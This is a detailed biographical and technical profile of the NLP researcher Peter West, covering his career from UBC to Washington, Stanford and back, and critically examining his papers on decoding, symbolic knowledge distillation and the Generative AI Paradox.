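# Peter West: career and research on language models

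## Career, institutions and collaborators

Peter West is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver who studies what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can and cannot do. His field is natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Three ideas recur in his papers. Small models can rival much larger ones if researchers choose the training data and the method of generating text well. A model may write like an expert without the understanding a human expert would need. And the training that makes a model helpful and well-behaved can weaken abilities it had before.

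Peter West and Robert West are different people, though both work on natural language processing and have Stanford connections. Robert West is an associate professor at EPFL in Lausanne and received his doctorate from Stanford in 2016, according to his EPFL staff page.

### Some basic terms

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, high for "Paris", low for "Lyon" and close to zero for "because". It generates text by repeatedly adding a word and predicting again. In "large language model", "large" refers to the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

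The model supplies only probabilities, and a decoding procedure turns them into text. The simplest procedure takes the most probable word every time. Another draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same opening leads to different continuations on different runs. More elaborate procedures keep several unfinished sentences at once and drop the weaker ones as they go. A better decoding procedure can improve the text without changing the model.

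A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. If asked a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. An aligned model is a base model trained further, on examples, human preferences or rewards, to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The chatbots most people use are aligned models.

### From physics to computer science

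West entered UBC in 2013 intending to study physics. On orientation day, someone advised his cohort to take the introductory computer science course to learn some programming. "That course was what got me into coding," he told UBC Computer Science when it announced his appointment to the faculty. He graduated in 2017 with an honours degree in computer science.

His first research, in 2014 and 2015, was on detecting proteins with fluorescent microcapillaries, very thin tubes that serve as optical sensors. He did this work with Al Meldrum at the University of Alberta and co-authored two papers on such sensors in *Optics Express*. In 2016 he moved to computational biology, working in Sara Mostafavi's group at UBC on a method for identifying genes that distinguish several classes. Undergraduate awards from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, funded his work in all three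 years. Of the subjects he tried, he was most interested in the intersection of artificial intelligence and language, and he applied to graduate school.

### Washington and the internships

West did his doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle from 2017 to 2024. His adviser was Yejin Choi, a leading researcher on common sense in machines, the everyday knowledge that people rarely write down because everyone has it. Choi became a MacArthur Fellow in 2022. An NSERC postgraduate scholarship worth 63,000 Canadian dollars over three years funded part of West's studies.

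Not all of his graduate work concerned language models. He contributed to two papers on training neural networks across many machines in data centres, with Liang Luo, Arvind Krishnamurthy and Luis Ceze among the co-authors, and to one on using text in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. His first paper with Choi was *BottleSum* (2019), a method for summarising sentences without any human-written summaries to learn from. He presented it as a talk at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in the field. (Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, which review and reject papers much as journals do.)

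West also had a long association with the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, but never held a staff post there. His CV from about early 2024 lists several research internships at the institute between 2019 and 2023, all with the Mosaic team and hosted by Ronan Le Bras, Chandra Bhagavatula and Choi. In 2020 he was also an intern at Microsoft Research, where he worked with Chris Quirk and Michel Galley on testing whether a model's text keeps to the facts in a document it has been given.

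In this field the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work. Up to the date of that CV, West was the sole first author of five language papers, and four of them were internship projects. Three came from the Allen Institute: *Reflective Decoding* (2021), *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), which trains a small model on knowledge written out by a larger one, and *NovaCOMET* (2023). The fourth was the Microsoft paper, and the fifth, *BottleSum*, was not an internship project.

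According to UBC Computer Science's announcement, West started out generating training data from large models and building algorithms for smaller ones, but partway through his doctorate the large models began to solve many of the tasks he and his colleagues had been working on. Near the end of the degree, he said, his research "became more about understanding the limits of these models."

His publication record broadly fits his account, but the shift was less neat than he describes. Several papers on the limits of models date from 2023: one on ambiguous sentences, one on multi-step reasoning, one on keeping track of what different characters in a story believe, and one that introduced the Generative AI Paradox, the hypothesis that models can produce expert-like work without matching understanding. But he was looking for failures as early as 2021, in a paper with Sean Welleck on where neural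 networks go wrong in symbolic mathematics. He also continued working on small models in 2023, when *NovaCOMET* and two related projects appeared. He seems to have pursued both lines of work at the same time, with his emphasis moving from small models to limits.

### Stanford

After his doctorate, West was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University with the linguist Christopher Potts, supported by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He had already accepted the faculty job at UBC. He and Potts compared base models with aligned ones, which added a third recurring idea to his research. In December 2024 he sat on a panel about the future of natural language processing at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and in March 2025 he spoke at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

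Choi moved to Stanford too. Choi now holds a professorship in computer science there and is a senior fellow of the same institute.

### Collaborators

West lists 26 papers and preprints (papers that researchers post before a conference or journal has accepted them) in the CV of about early 2024. The list leaves out the optics, data-centre and causal inference papers. It grows quickly: one paper from 2019, two from 2020, four from 2021, six from 2022 and thirteen from 2023. The co-authors who matter most for his career are these:

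| Co-author | Papers shared with West, of 26 | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Yejin Choi | 25 | *BottleSum* (2019) |
| Ximing Lu | 16 | *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2021) |
| Liwei Jiang | 10 | *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) |
| Ronan Le Bras | 10 | *NovaCOMET* (2023) |
| Chandra Bhagavatula | 9 | *I2D2* (2023) |
| Sean Welleck | 8 | *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) |
| Ari Holtzman | 4 | *Surface Form Competition* (2021) |
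| Faeze Brahman | 4 | *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2023) |
| Nouha Dziri | 4 | *Faith and Fate* (2023) |
| Vered Shwartz | 3 | *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020) |

Choi is the last author of 22 of the 25 papers she shares with West. That is normal for an adviser and student, but it makes it hard to tell which ideas were his. Choi was plainly interested in small models too. In 2021 she gave two talks with "David V.S. Goliath" in the title, both about the era of giant networks, and that October she presented symbolic knowledge distillation at Georgia Tech, the year before the paper came out at a conference.

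West's own contribution is probably clearest in the seven papers he led or co-led. He was sole first author of five. He shared first authorship of *Surface Form Competition* with Holtzman, and of *The Generative AI Paradox* with Lu, Dziri, Brahman and Linjie Li. He had a supporting role on the remaining 19, sometimes a large one (second author on *NeuroLogic Decoding*) and sometimes clearly smaller (seventh of sixteen on *Faith and Fate*, a study of how models fail at problems with many steps).

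Lu is West's most frequent collaborator after Choi. She was first author of the papers on controlling a model's output through decoding, and she co-authored four of the seven papers that West led or co-led. Welleck worked on several of the same decoding and self-correction projects and led the mathematics paper. Dziri's and Brahman's papers with West all date from 2023. Jiang regularly co-authored papers with West from 2022 on, but was never first author.

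Holtzman co-wrote only four of the papers on the list. He was second author on *BottleSum*, West's first language paper, and he led the only paper of the 26 without Choi, *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), which he and West wrote with Luke Zettlemoyer. Its subtitle is a question about how researchers can make sense of large language model behaviour, which is close to how West now describes his own programme. He and West also co-wrote a 2024 paper on whether training a model to act makes it worse at predicting text.

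Shwartz was the first author of *Self-Talk*, an early attempt to have a model generate questions and use its own answers as background knowledge. She was part of Choi's circle at the time. She is now a professor in the department that West has joined, and in 2025 the two published *BottleHumor* with EunJeong Hwang. It presents a method for explaining jokes in cartoons and memes, based on the principle behind *BottleSum* from six years earlier.

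### Awards

Three of West's papers have won prizes at major conferences, and in each case someone else was the first author.

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, which presents a decoding method that looks ahead before it chooses each word, won the best method paper award at NAACL 2022, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Lu led the work, and West and Welleck were joint second authors. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, led by Melanie Sclar with West as third author, won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2023. The paper on SODA, a collection of more than a million machine-written conversations, won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2023 in the dialogue and interactive systems category. Hyunwoo Kim was its first author and West its fourth.

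The prizes are good evidence that he belonged to a very productive group, but weaker evidence about him individually. Neither *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* nor *The Generative AI Paradox*, the two papers most closely associated with him, won one of them.

### Back at UBC

West returned to UBC as an assistant professor of computer science in 2025. He had taken his first degree there and given a talk to its language processing group in 2022. UBC Computer Science said he planned to continue his work on the limits of AI, in particular by looking for new tests that cover "edge cases", unusual requests on which a model breaks down. He is also still interested in small models. UBC's *Researchers Focused on Fundamental Methods in AI* lists distillation, compact models and decoding algorithms among his interests, along with model evaluation and the limits of AI. His colleagues in language research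 include Shwartz, Giuseppe Carenini and Hila Gonen, who also arrived in 2025.

West gives his title as assistant professor and CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. The chairs are a government-backed scheme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to recruit and keep AI researchers. Each chair is attached to one of three national institutes (Amii, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto) and brings five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). By May 2026 there were 143 chairs (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

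The only source for the title is West himself. He is not among the new and renewed chairs that CIFAR announced in October 2025 and May 2026, or in the December 2025 round reported by Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Amii (2025) did not list him among its additions that December either. These absences are only weak evidence against the claim, since each list covers a single round of appointments rather than the full membership, but they leave his starting date unclear. West has certainly worked with Amii, lecturing on language models at its summer school in July 2025.

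His research group has two doctoral and three master's students. It is recruiting slowly, with room for one or two more students in the next admissions round. He teaches a graduate course, CPSC 532B. As a student, he was a teaching assistant five times, first at UBC for courses on programming and models of computation, and later at Washington for algorithms and natural language processing.

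## Getting more from small models: decoding and distillation

Most of West's doctoral papers rest on the idea that a language model often has abilities that the usual way of running it leaves unused, and that a better algorithm can draw them out without a larger model or more human-labelled data. He focused at first on the shortage of labelled data. In 2019, a summarising system might learn from hundreds of thousands or even millions of texts paired with summaries. As late as 2022, West gave a talk called "Making NLP Less Supervised with Natural Language Generators". By 2024, his focus had shifted to model size. In *Hidden Capabilities and Counterintuitive Limits in Large Language Models*, West (2024) proposed a field in which "compact language models share the forefront with extreme scale models".

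### Decoding

West, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *BottleSum*, summarised single sentences with the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and no example summaries. They took their rule for what to keep from information theory. The information bottleneck principle, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues formulated in 1999, defines a good summary as one that discards as much of the source as possible while still predicting something else of interest. For the "something else", West and colleagues chose the next sentence of the document. In symbols, the summary should minimise

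I(summary; source) − β × I(summary; next sentence)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one text reveals about another, and β sets how much relevance counts against brevity.

The paper's example is a sentence about Hong Kong that mentions its population of over 7 million and its past under British rule. The next sentence reports the city's return to Chinese control in 1997. The method drops the population because, unlike the mention of British rule, it doesn't help predict that next sentence. Most earlier methods of this kind looked for a summary from which one could reconstruct the original sentence, so they would tend to keep the population.

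The algorithm starts with the full sentence and tries deleting every run of one to three consecutive words. It accepts a deletion only if the shorter version has a higher probability under GPT-2. Of the accepted versions at each length, it continues from the one that makes the next sentence most probable. Finally, it returns the version of any length that best predicts the next sentence.

Human judges compared summaries of 100 news sentences. They preferred BottleSum's in 61% of cases and those of the best earlier system that needed no example summaries in 5%. The evidence for the next-sentence idea is weaker. As a control, West and colleagues ran the same deletion procedure with the original sentence in place of the next one, and the judges split almost evenly (37% for BottleSum, 41% for the control). BottleSum narrowly beat the control on the main automatic measure, but it also only narrowly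 beat an unchanged copy of the input.

The paper's second method mattered more in hindsight. West and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on about 100,000 sentences and trained GPT-2 on the results. Unlike the algorithm, the trained model didn't need to see the next sentence, and judges preferred its summaries to the algorithm's by 43% to 30%. West's later work on distillation follows the same pattern, in which a model trained on machine-written examples outperforms the system that produced them.

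The NeuroLogic papers are about controlling what a model writes. A model that writes a recipe from garlic, steak and soy sauce may leave out the garlic or add pork, even after training on hundreds of thousands of recipes. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) builds the requirements into the decoding procedure instead of relying on training. The user states them as a logical formula, a list of conditions that must all hold, some of which may allow alternatives. For example, "garlic" must appear, "steak" or "beef" must appear, and "pork" must not.

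The procedure builds on beam search, the standard method of extending several unfinished sentences at once. At each step it considers every possible next word for each sentence and discards continuations that break a ban, are too improbable, or meet too few conditions. It then groups the rest by which conditions they have already met, and keeps the best from each group in turn until the available places are full. Without the groups, the search would fill up with sentences that use the easy words early and have no natural place left for the hard ones. A sentence also earns a small bonus for beginning a required phrase, such as by including "apple" when the phrase is "apple tree". The procedure needs roughly as many calls to the model as ordinary beam search, whereas the number of calls in one earlier method doubled with every added condition.

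In one of their tests, CommonGen, a model must write a sentence about an everyday scene using a few given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". GPT-2 with no training for the task used 8.3% of the words under beam search and 96.0% under NeuroLogic. Because the untrained model doesn't follow the list under beam search, a fairer comparison is GPT-2 trained on the task, which rose from 82.2% to 97.7%. Lu and colleagues also found that small models without task training, run with NeuroLogic, often beat considerably larger trained ones run with beam search. In translation into German, requiring the correct grammatical gender for the people in a sentence raised gender accuracy from 60.5% to 91.0%.

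NeuroLogic raises a word's score for meeting a condition now, but not for making a condition easier to meet later. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of how likely the conditions are to be met later. The idea comes from A\* search, a classic method for finding routes, which ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. For text, the first part is the log-probability of the words already written. To get the second, the procedure runs the model a few words ahead from each candidate and takes the highest probability that the required word reaches along the way. Suppose the sentence must contain "snow", and "summer" is more probable than "winter" as the next word. The procedure chooses "winter" because "snow" is much more likely to appear after it.

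Given the words "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", the older method produced "Piece of wood used for cutting" and the newer one "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw". With off-the-shelf GPT-2, the average overall rating from human judges rose from 2.50 to 2.70 on a three-point scale. The newer method takes more computing time because most of the text it generates ahead is discarded, so Lu and colleagues tried only one simple form of lookahead with the off-the-shelf model.

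SymbolicToM, the method in Sclar's prize-winning 2023 paper, applies a similar approach to stories whose characters hold different beliefs. It uses graphs to record what each character believes and what each thinks the others believe, so an existing model can answer questions about the story without further training.

### Surface form competition

Multiple-choice tests can understate what a language model is able to do. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) examined a common way of running these tests, which is to compute the probability of each option after the question and choose the highest. A model divides its probability among all possible strings, so strings with the same meaning compete for it. If "computer" and "PC" are both right, each gets only part of the probability of the correct answer. If only "PC" is on the list, a wrong option can have a higher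 probability.

Their correction divides one probability by another:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain prompt)

The domain prompt is a short text that sets up the right kind of answer without giving the question. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because". The score therefore measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, and an answer no longer suffers for being a rare phrase. (The logarithm of the score is the "domain conditional pointwise mutual information" of the paper.)

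One question in the paper asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" but not "bathtub", the obvious answer, which takes much of the probability. With invented numbers:

| Option | P(answer \| question) | P(answer \| domain prompt) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 200 |
| puddle | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |

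On raw probability "puddle" wins by five to one. After the division "whirlpool bath" wins by ten to one.

The correction can raise accuracy as much as using a much bigger model does. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) scored 33.2% by raw probability and 58.0% with the correction. A GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 42.8% with the correction, well above the largest model without it. Raw probability is a weak baseline, though. Many researchers already averaged the log-probability over the length of the answer, which brought the largest model to 43.8%. The correction also does worse than other methods on three of the datasets. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a described scene continues, the largest model scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with length averaging.

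*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) sets a limit on how much this competition can explain. Competition can change the model's choice only if the probability outside the listed options is larger than the gap between the top two. If the top two have 50% and 30%, and everything off the list adds up to 15%, regrouping synonyms cannot reverse their order. In the bath example, nearly all the probability lies off the list, so competition could have changed the model's choice.

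### Symbolic knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation, as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, trains a small student model to match the probabilities that a large teacher assigns. For free text, that would mean matching probabilities over every possible string, which nobody can compute. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021; conference version 2022), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues instead sampled text from the teacher and trained the student on it. Given enough samples, this amounts to the same objective, which is to minimise the student's average −log P(text) over texts drawn from the teacher.

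The method needs only the teacher's text, which mattered because GPT-3 was available only through a paid interface that did not provide its full probabilities. Another advantage of text is that people can read it, judge it and discard parts of it, which is what "symbolic" refers to.

The knowledge was common sense about causes and effects, in the format of ATOMIC, a collection written by crowd workers. Each entry links an event to an inference through a fixed relation. For example, if X starts running, X gets in shape, and X can't sing a song if X can't remember the lyrics. West and colleagues used seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations. They prompted GPT-3 with ten example events at a time, drawn from a pool of 100 written by people, and it produced 165,000 new events. They then generated ten inferences for each event and relation. After they removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million statements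 remained, compared with about 609,000 in the matching part of ATOMIC. They estimated that this cost roughly $6,000 and that the human-written collection cost $40,000.

Generating many statements was easier than making them good. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the machine's statements, compared with 86.8% of ATOMIC's. West and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, called a critic, on human judgments of 10,000 generated statements to predict whether a person would accept a statement. The critic catches both clumsy wording and faulty logic, such as the claim that X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Removing the worst fifth of the statements raised acceptance to 88.4%, above ATOMIC's rate. The strictest filter left 2.5 million statements, still four times as many as in ATOMIC, and raters accepted 96.4% of them.

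The students were copies of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. West and colleagues trained them on different versions of the collection and had people rate their inferences about events they had not seen:

| Training text | Statements | Raters accept | Student's inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, human-written | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
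| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 itself scored 73.3% on the same test, so every student beat its teacher.

Much of the student's gain over GPT-3 comes from filtering. GPT-3 produced good and bad statements, the critic removed most of the bad ones, and the student learned from what was left. The filter accounts for nine of the fourteen points between GPT-3 and the best student. The other five are harder to explain, because the student trained on unfiltered text also beat GPT-3. West and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-3's mistakes may drop out in training, and that a model devoted to one narrow task does better than a general one, but they left the question open. One plausible mechanism is that errors vary from sample to sample while correct patterns recur, so the student mostly learns the patterns.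 Because the critic sometimes rejects every answer, they also left out GPT-3 combined with the critic, which may be the fairest baseline.

The claim that the student is 100 times smaller than its teacher is also true only for Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which generated just the events. The inferences, which make up most of the text, came from a smaller and cheaper version called Curie, because 12 million generations from Davinci would have cost too much. The student was therefore less than 100 times smaller than the model that generated most of the text.

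West and colleagues' method relied on people to write the examples in the prompts, design the relations and supply the 10,000 verdicts. Without the verdicts, the machine's collection was worse than the human one. The researchers concluded that their method does not require human-authored knowledge, which is true in the sense that nobody wrote the six million statements by hand. It would be more accurate to say that human work moved from writing statements to judging them, which is much cheaper.

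The comparison is also uneven, since the critic filtered GPT-3's statements but not ATOMIC's. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix filtered both. With each collection cut to 40% of its size, raters accepted 91.7% of the statements in each. GPT-3 was clearly ahead only when a fifth or less remained, with 98.3% accepted against ATOMIC's 90.0%, and those two figures are based on about 60 test statements each. The advantage in scale and cost looks solid, but much of the advantage in quality comes from the filter.

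Others in the group soon built on the collection. For *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3.5 write 1.5 million conversations from the collection's statements about social life. Raters judged these more natural than conversations from two widely used human-written sets. In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed relations with free-form questions and cut the cost of generation to about $400. They still needed 20,000 human judgements of plausibility, and their student model, at 11 billion parameters, was not especially small.

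### Teachers that cannot do the task

Distillation from GPT-3 still depends on scale, because someone has to build the large teacher first. Results in the same appendix suggested that a weaker teacher might be good enough if it wrote more and the filter was stricter. Only 71.7% of statements from GPT-J, an open model that researchers could run themselves, were accepted, well below the rate for GPT-3, but this rose to 88.0% after a critic removed half of them. I2D2 (2023) tried this approach with GPT-2 as the teacher. It used NeuroLogic to improve GPT-2's statements about everyday things ("birds can fly"), then repeatedly trained the model on its own better output.

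Jung, West and colleagues went further in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. Their teacher model, GPT-2 XL, cannot paraphrase a sentence on request, so they instead gave it a few sentences of context and sampled 100 possible next sentences. When the context is informative enough, many of these say nearly the same thing in different words. Every pair is a candidate paraphrase, though most are bad paraphrases.

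Three filters select the good pairs. The first keeps a pair only if a small model judges that each sentence implies the other. The second rejects pairs whose sentences share too many words or too much grammatical structure, and the third removes near-duplicates. Jung and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter student model on 400,000 surviving pairs, then trained it again on its own filtered paraphrases.

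On a standard test, the student scored 67.1 on a measure of how well paraphrases keep the meaning while changing the words. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, scored 67.7, and the same small model trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases scored 62.9. The filters select for much the same qualities as this measure, which favours the method, but human raters broadly agreed with the scores. On a three-point scale, they rated the student more faithful to the original than ChatGPT (2.55 against 2.37) and slightly less fluent (2.74 against 2.80).

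Jung and colleagues also tested whether the filters alone explained the result. They applied the same filters to ChatGPT's paraphrases and trained the small model on the pairs that remained, but it scored only 64.1. Just 340,000 of ChatGPT's 2.1 million pairs had passed, mostly because the others were too similar to each other or to their originals. So the variety of GPT-2's output mattered too. The method depends on the implication model's judgement, and it suits paraphrase unusually well because good pairs occur by chance and a program can recognise them. It is less clear whether the method would work for tasks where good answers are rare or hard to check.

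### The same ideas at UBC

BottleHumor (2025) returns to the information bottleneck. It uses models that handle both images and text to generate background knowledge about a cartoon or meme, then refines that knowledge over several rounds to keep what helps explain the joke. Like BottleSum, it needs no labelled examples.

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), Hwang, Yin and colleagues, including West, combined lookahead with training on model-written text. Two simulated people have conflicting goals. For example, one might want to keep the only blanket on a cold camping trip while the other wants to share it. Before each turn, the model writes two guesses about what both people believe, want and feel, and two possible remarks for each guess. The program simulates up to four turns of conversation following each remark, and another model, Gemini-Flash, scores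 how far each person got what they wanted. The model is then trained on its best guesses and remarks.

Training on model-written text was the central idea of symbolic knowledge distillation. Here it is one step in a longer method, which has no critic trained on human judgments. The gains are uneven. On a ten-point scale for reaching goals, a trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.84, up from 5.93 when it was only prompted to think about mental states. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.30 to 7.67 in the same comparison. In those tests each model talked to a copy of itself. On a harder set of scenarios, where the partner was an untrained model, the trained 3-billion-parameter model did worse on its own goals than the prompted version with two of four partners. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the conversations. Hwang and colleagues found its scores stable over three runs, but people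 might not give the same scores.

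## Generating without understanding: the Generative AI Paradox

Symbolic knowledge distillation used one model to write statements and another to judge them. People rarely need a separate judge, since someone who can write a good summary of an article can almost always recognise one. But West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models, which are trained directly to reproduce expert work, may learn to produce it without the understanding a person would need first. The paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", reverses the physicist Richard Feynman's statement "What I cannot create, I do not understand".

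West and his co-authors posted the paper in 2023 and presented it the next year at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. They wanted to explain why models such as GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney could produce work in seconds that would challenge an expert, yet still made mistakes that few non-experts would make.

### The hypothesis

For a given task t, let g be a score for generating answers and u a score for understanding them. The hypothesis is then

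g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, people who produce work as good as the model's will understand that kind of work better than the model does, by more than some margin ε. West and colleagues do not fix the margin, except to say that it should be reasonably large. Here is the formula with invented scores for summarising:

| | Writes an acceptable summary | Picks the right summary |
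|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 95% |
| Model A | 90% | 70% |
| Model B | 90% | 93% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% |

If ε is 10 points, Model A's gap of 25 points fits the hypothesis, and Model B's gap of 2 doesn't. Model C has to be compared with a different group of people, who write an acceptable summary only 60% of the time. If they still pick the right summary 85% of the time, Model C fits too, even though it is better at picking summaries than at writing them, because the hypothesis compares models with people and doesn't require a model's understanding to be worse than its writing.

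It is also much weaker than the claim that models understand nothing, and West and colleagues do not make that claim. They use "understanding" only for what a model can demonstrate, and a model could demonstrate a good deal of understanding but still less than people who write equally well.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, a model must pick the right answer from several candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it must answer questions about something a model has generated.

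### Picking the right answer

For the selective tests of language, West and colleagues used 13 existing datasets on dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write answers, which crowdworkers judged acceptable or not. They also had the model choose answers from a list.

In one item, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink. When asked why, GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the day's stress. But when given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar", which only repeats what he did.

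On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing among given answers. Both models did so on 7 of them. Crowdworkers who compared GPT-4's answers directly with human ones often preferred GPT-4's because of their length, style and detail.

The human side of this comparison is weaker than it looks. The "human" answers were reference answers that came with the datasets, and nobody wrote new ones for the study. Some are very terse, such as "settle down" for the question about Austin, and someone trying to answer well would probably do better. The human scores for picking answers came from a pool of 130 workers whom the researchers had selected for careful work. The hypothesis is about people who do both tasks, but here different people did each. The terse reference answers and the selection of careful workers both make the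 predicted pattern easier to find.

The marking differed as well. A written answer counted if the judges found it acceptable, whereas a chosen answer had to match the dataset's. People faced the same rule, so it can't explain the whole gap, but picking from a list may still be a poor measure of what a model understands. West's earlier work on surface form competition had shown how far a multiple-choice score can depend on the scoring method. (GPT-4 gave its choices in words, so that particular problem need not apply here.)

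The most dramatic result came when the researchers made the wrong answers harder. An easy wrong answer was a correct answer for a different document. To make a hard one, they swapped up to two names or other details in the source for others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write a response to the altered version. If an article reports that Leeds beat Hull, the hard wrong summary might report that Hull beat Leeds. On XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time against easy wrong answers and 19% of the time against hard ones, while people stayed accurate throughout.

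A score of 19% is below what random guessing gives with five or fewer options, so GPT-4 was probably biased towards the wrong summaries. It may have missed the swapped details. But GPT-4 had also written the wrong summaries, while people had written the right ones, so it may have favoured its own style. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The drop was also far larger on XSUM than on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset and the only other one where the researchers varied the difficulty in this way.

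West and colleagues also found that people's scores for writing and picking rise together across datasets more steeply than GPT-4's do. That comparison is based on 13 data points, including XSUM with the hard wrong answers.

### Questions about a model's own text

In the interrogative tests, the model wrote a passage and then answered questions about it. For XSUM, it wrote an article to match a given summary, then had to pick the best summary of its own article. For a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given line, then chose the line that best continued it. West and colleagues kept only passages that people had judged correct, so that bad writing would not spoil the questions.

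GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made mistakes about their own passages, and people answering the same questions did consistently better. The researchers did not measure how well people answer questions about their own writing. They assumed near-perfect accuracy because collecting such text would have been complicated. The assumption seems reasonable for simple questions, since people usually know what they meant and the crowdworkers did well even on text by someone else. Still, half of the comparison that the hypothesis calls for rests on this assumption, and people do miss contradictions and ambiguities in their own drafts.

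The paper's best-known example comes from a separate, small set of questions that the authors wrote by hand to make GPT-4 fail. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before they build a house. When asked how many times one of the friends, Bob, had sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once. The authors count this as an error because the friends had been sketching for years. But the story describes only one particular sketch by Bob, and a human reader could give the same answer. Such examples illustrate the idea but give little evidence of how often models fail.

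Another experiment, in an appendix to the preprint version, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), had the opposite result. GPT-4 had to write text under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as its third word, "beach" as its seventh and "math" as its tenth. It was often better at judging whether its text obeyed the rules than at obeying them. The researchers suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to follow when writing. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because checking such rules is trivial for people, but it does show that the slogan about creating without understanding fails for some tasks.

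### Images

The image tests had the same two forms, but no single model did both jobs. Midjourney made the pictures. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture fits a caption, then chose the better of two pictures for each caption. These are the results for four sets of captions, with the largest OpenCLIP model:

| Captions | Midjourney's picture fits | OpenCLIP picks correctly | People pick correctly |
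|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 85.0% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80.4% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench (complex combinations) | 71.2% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench (long or unusual prompts) | 62.6% | 84.5% | 100.0% |

OpenCLIP chose the right picture almost 100% of the time when the wrong one came from a different caption. When Midjourney had made the wrong picture for the same caption but got some detail wrong, accuracy fell to about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored between 86% and 100% on these harder pairs.

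OpenCLIP falls short of people, but the researchers didn't test whether people fall short of Midjourney, because they never asked anyone to draw. They assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's style and would therefore score lower at generation. But the table measures whether a picture fits its caption, which depends little on style. A person might draw three cats beside a red chair badly and still get the number of cats right.

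Unlike the preprint's formula, the conference version has separate symbols for the generating and understanding models, which can be different systems according to a footnote. West and colleagues used separate systems for images because image generators were worse than specialised models at understanding pictures. That is fair to the technology, but it changes the claim. A gap between Midjourney and OpenCLIP mainly shows which branch of the field had advanced further, and is much weaker evidence about whether a single system can create what it doesn't understand. The language tests are better evidence for the hypothesis because the same model did both jobs.

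In the interrogative version, several other models answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures. People answered about 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the captions. The best version of BLIP-2, a fairly simple model for pictures and text, got 85% to 91% right, while Google's chatbot Bard, a more advanced system, got only 56% to 74%.

### Possible causes

West and colleagues offer several possible explanations, which their experiments did not test. The most basic is the training objective, which directly rewards a model for reproducing text or images and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. People learn in ways that go beyond reproducing what they have seen or heard.

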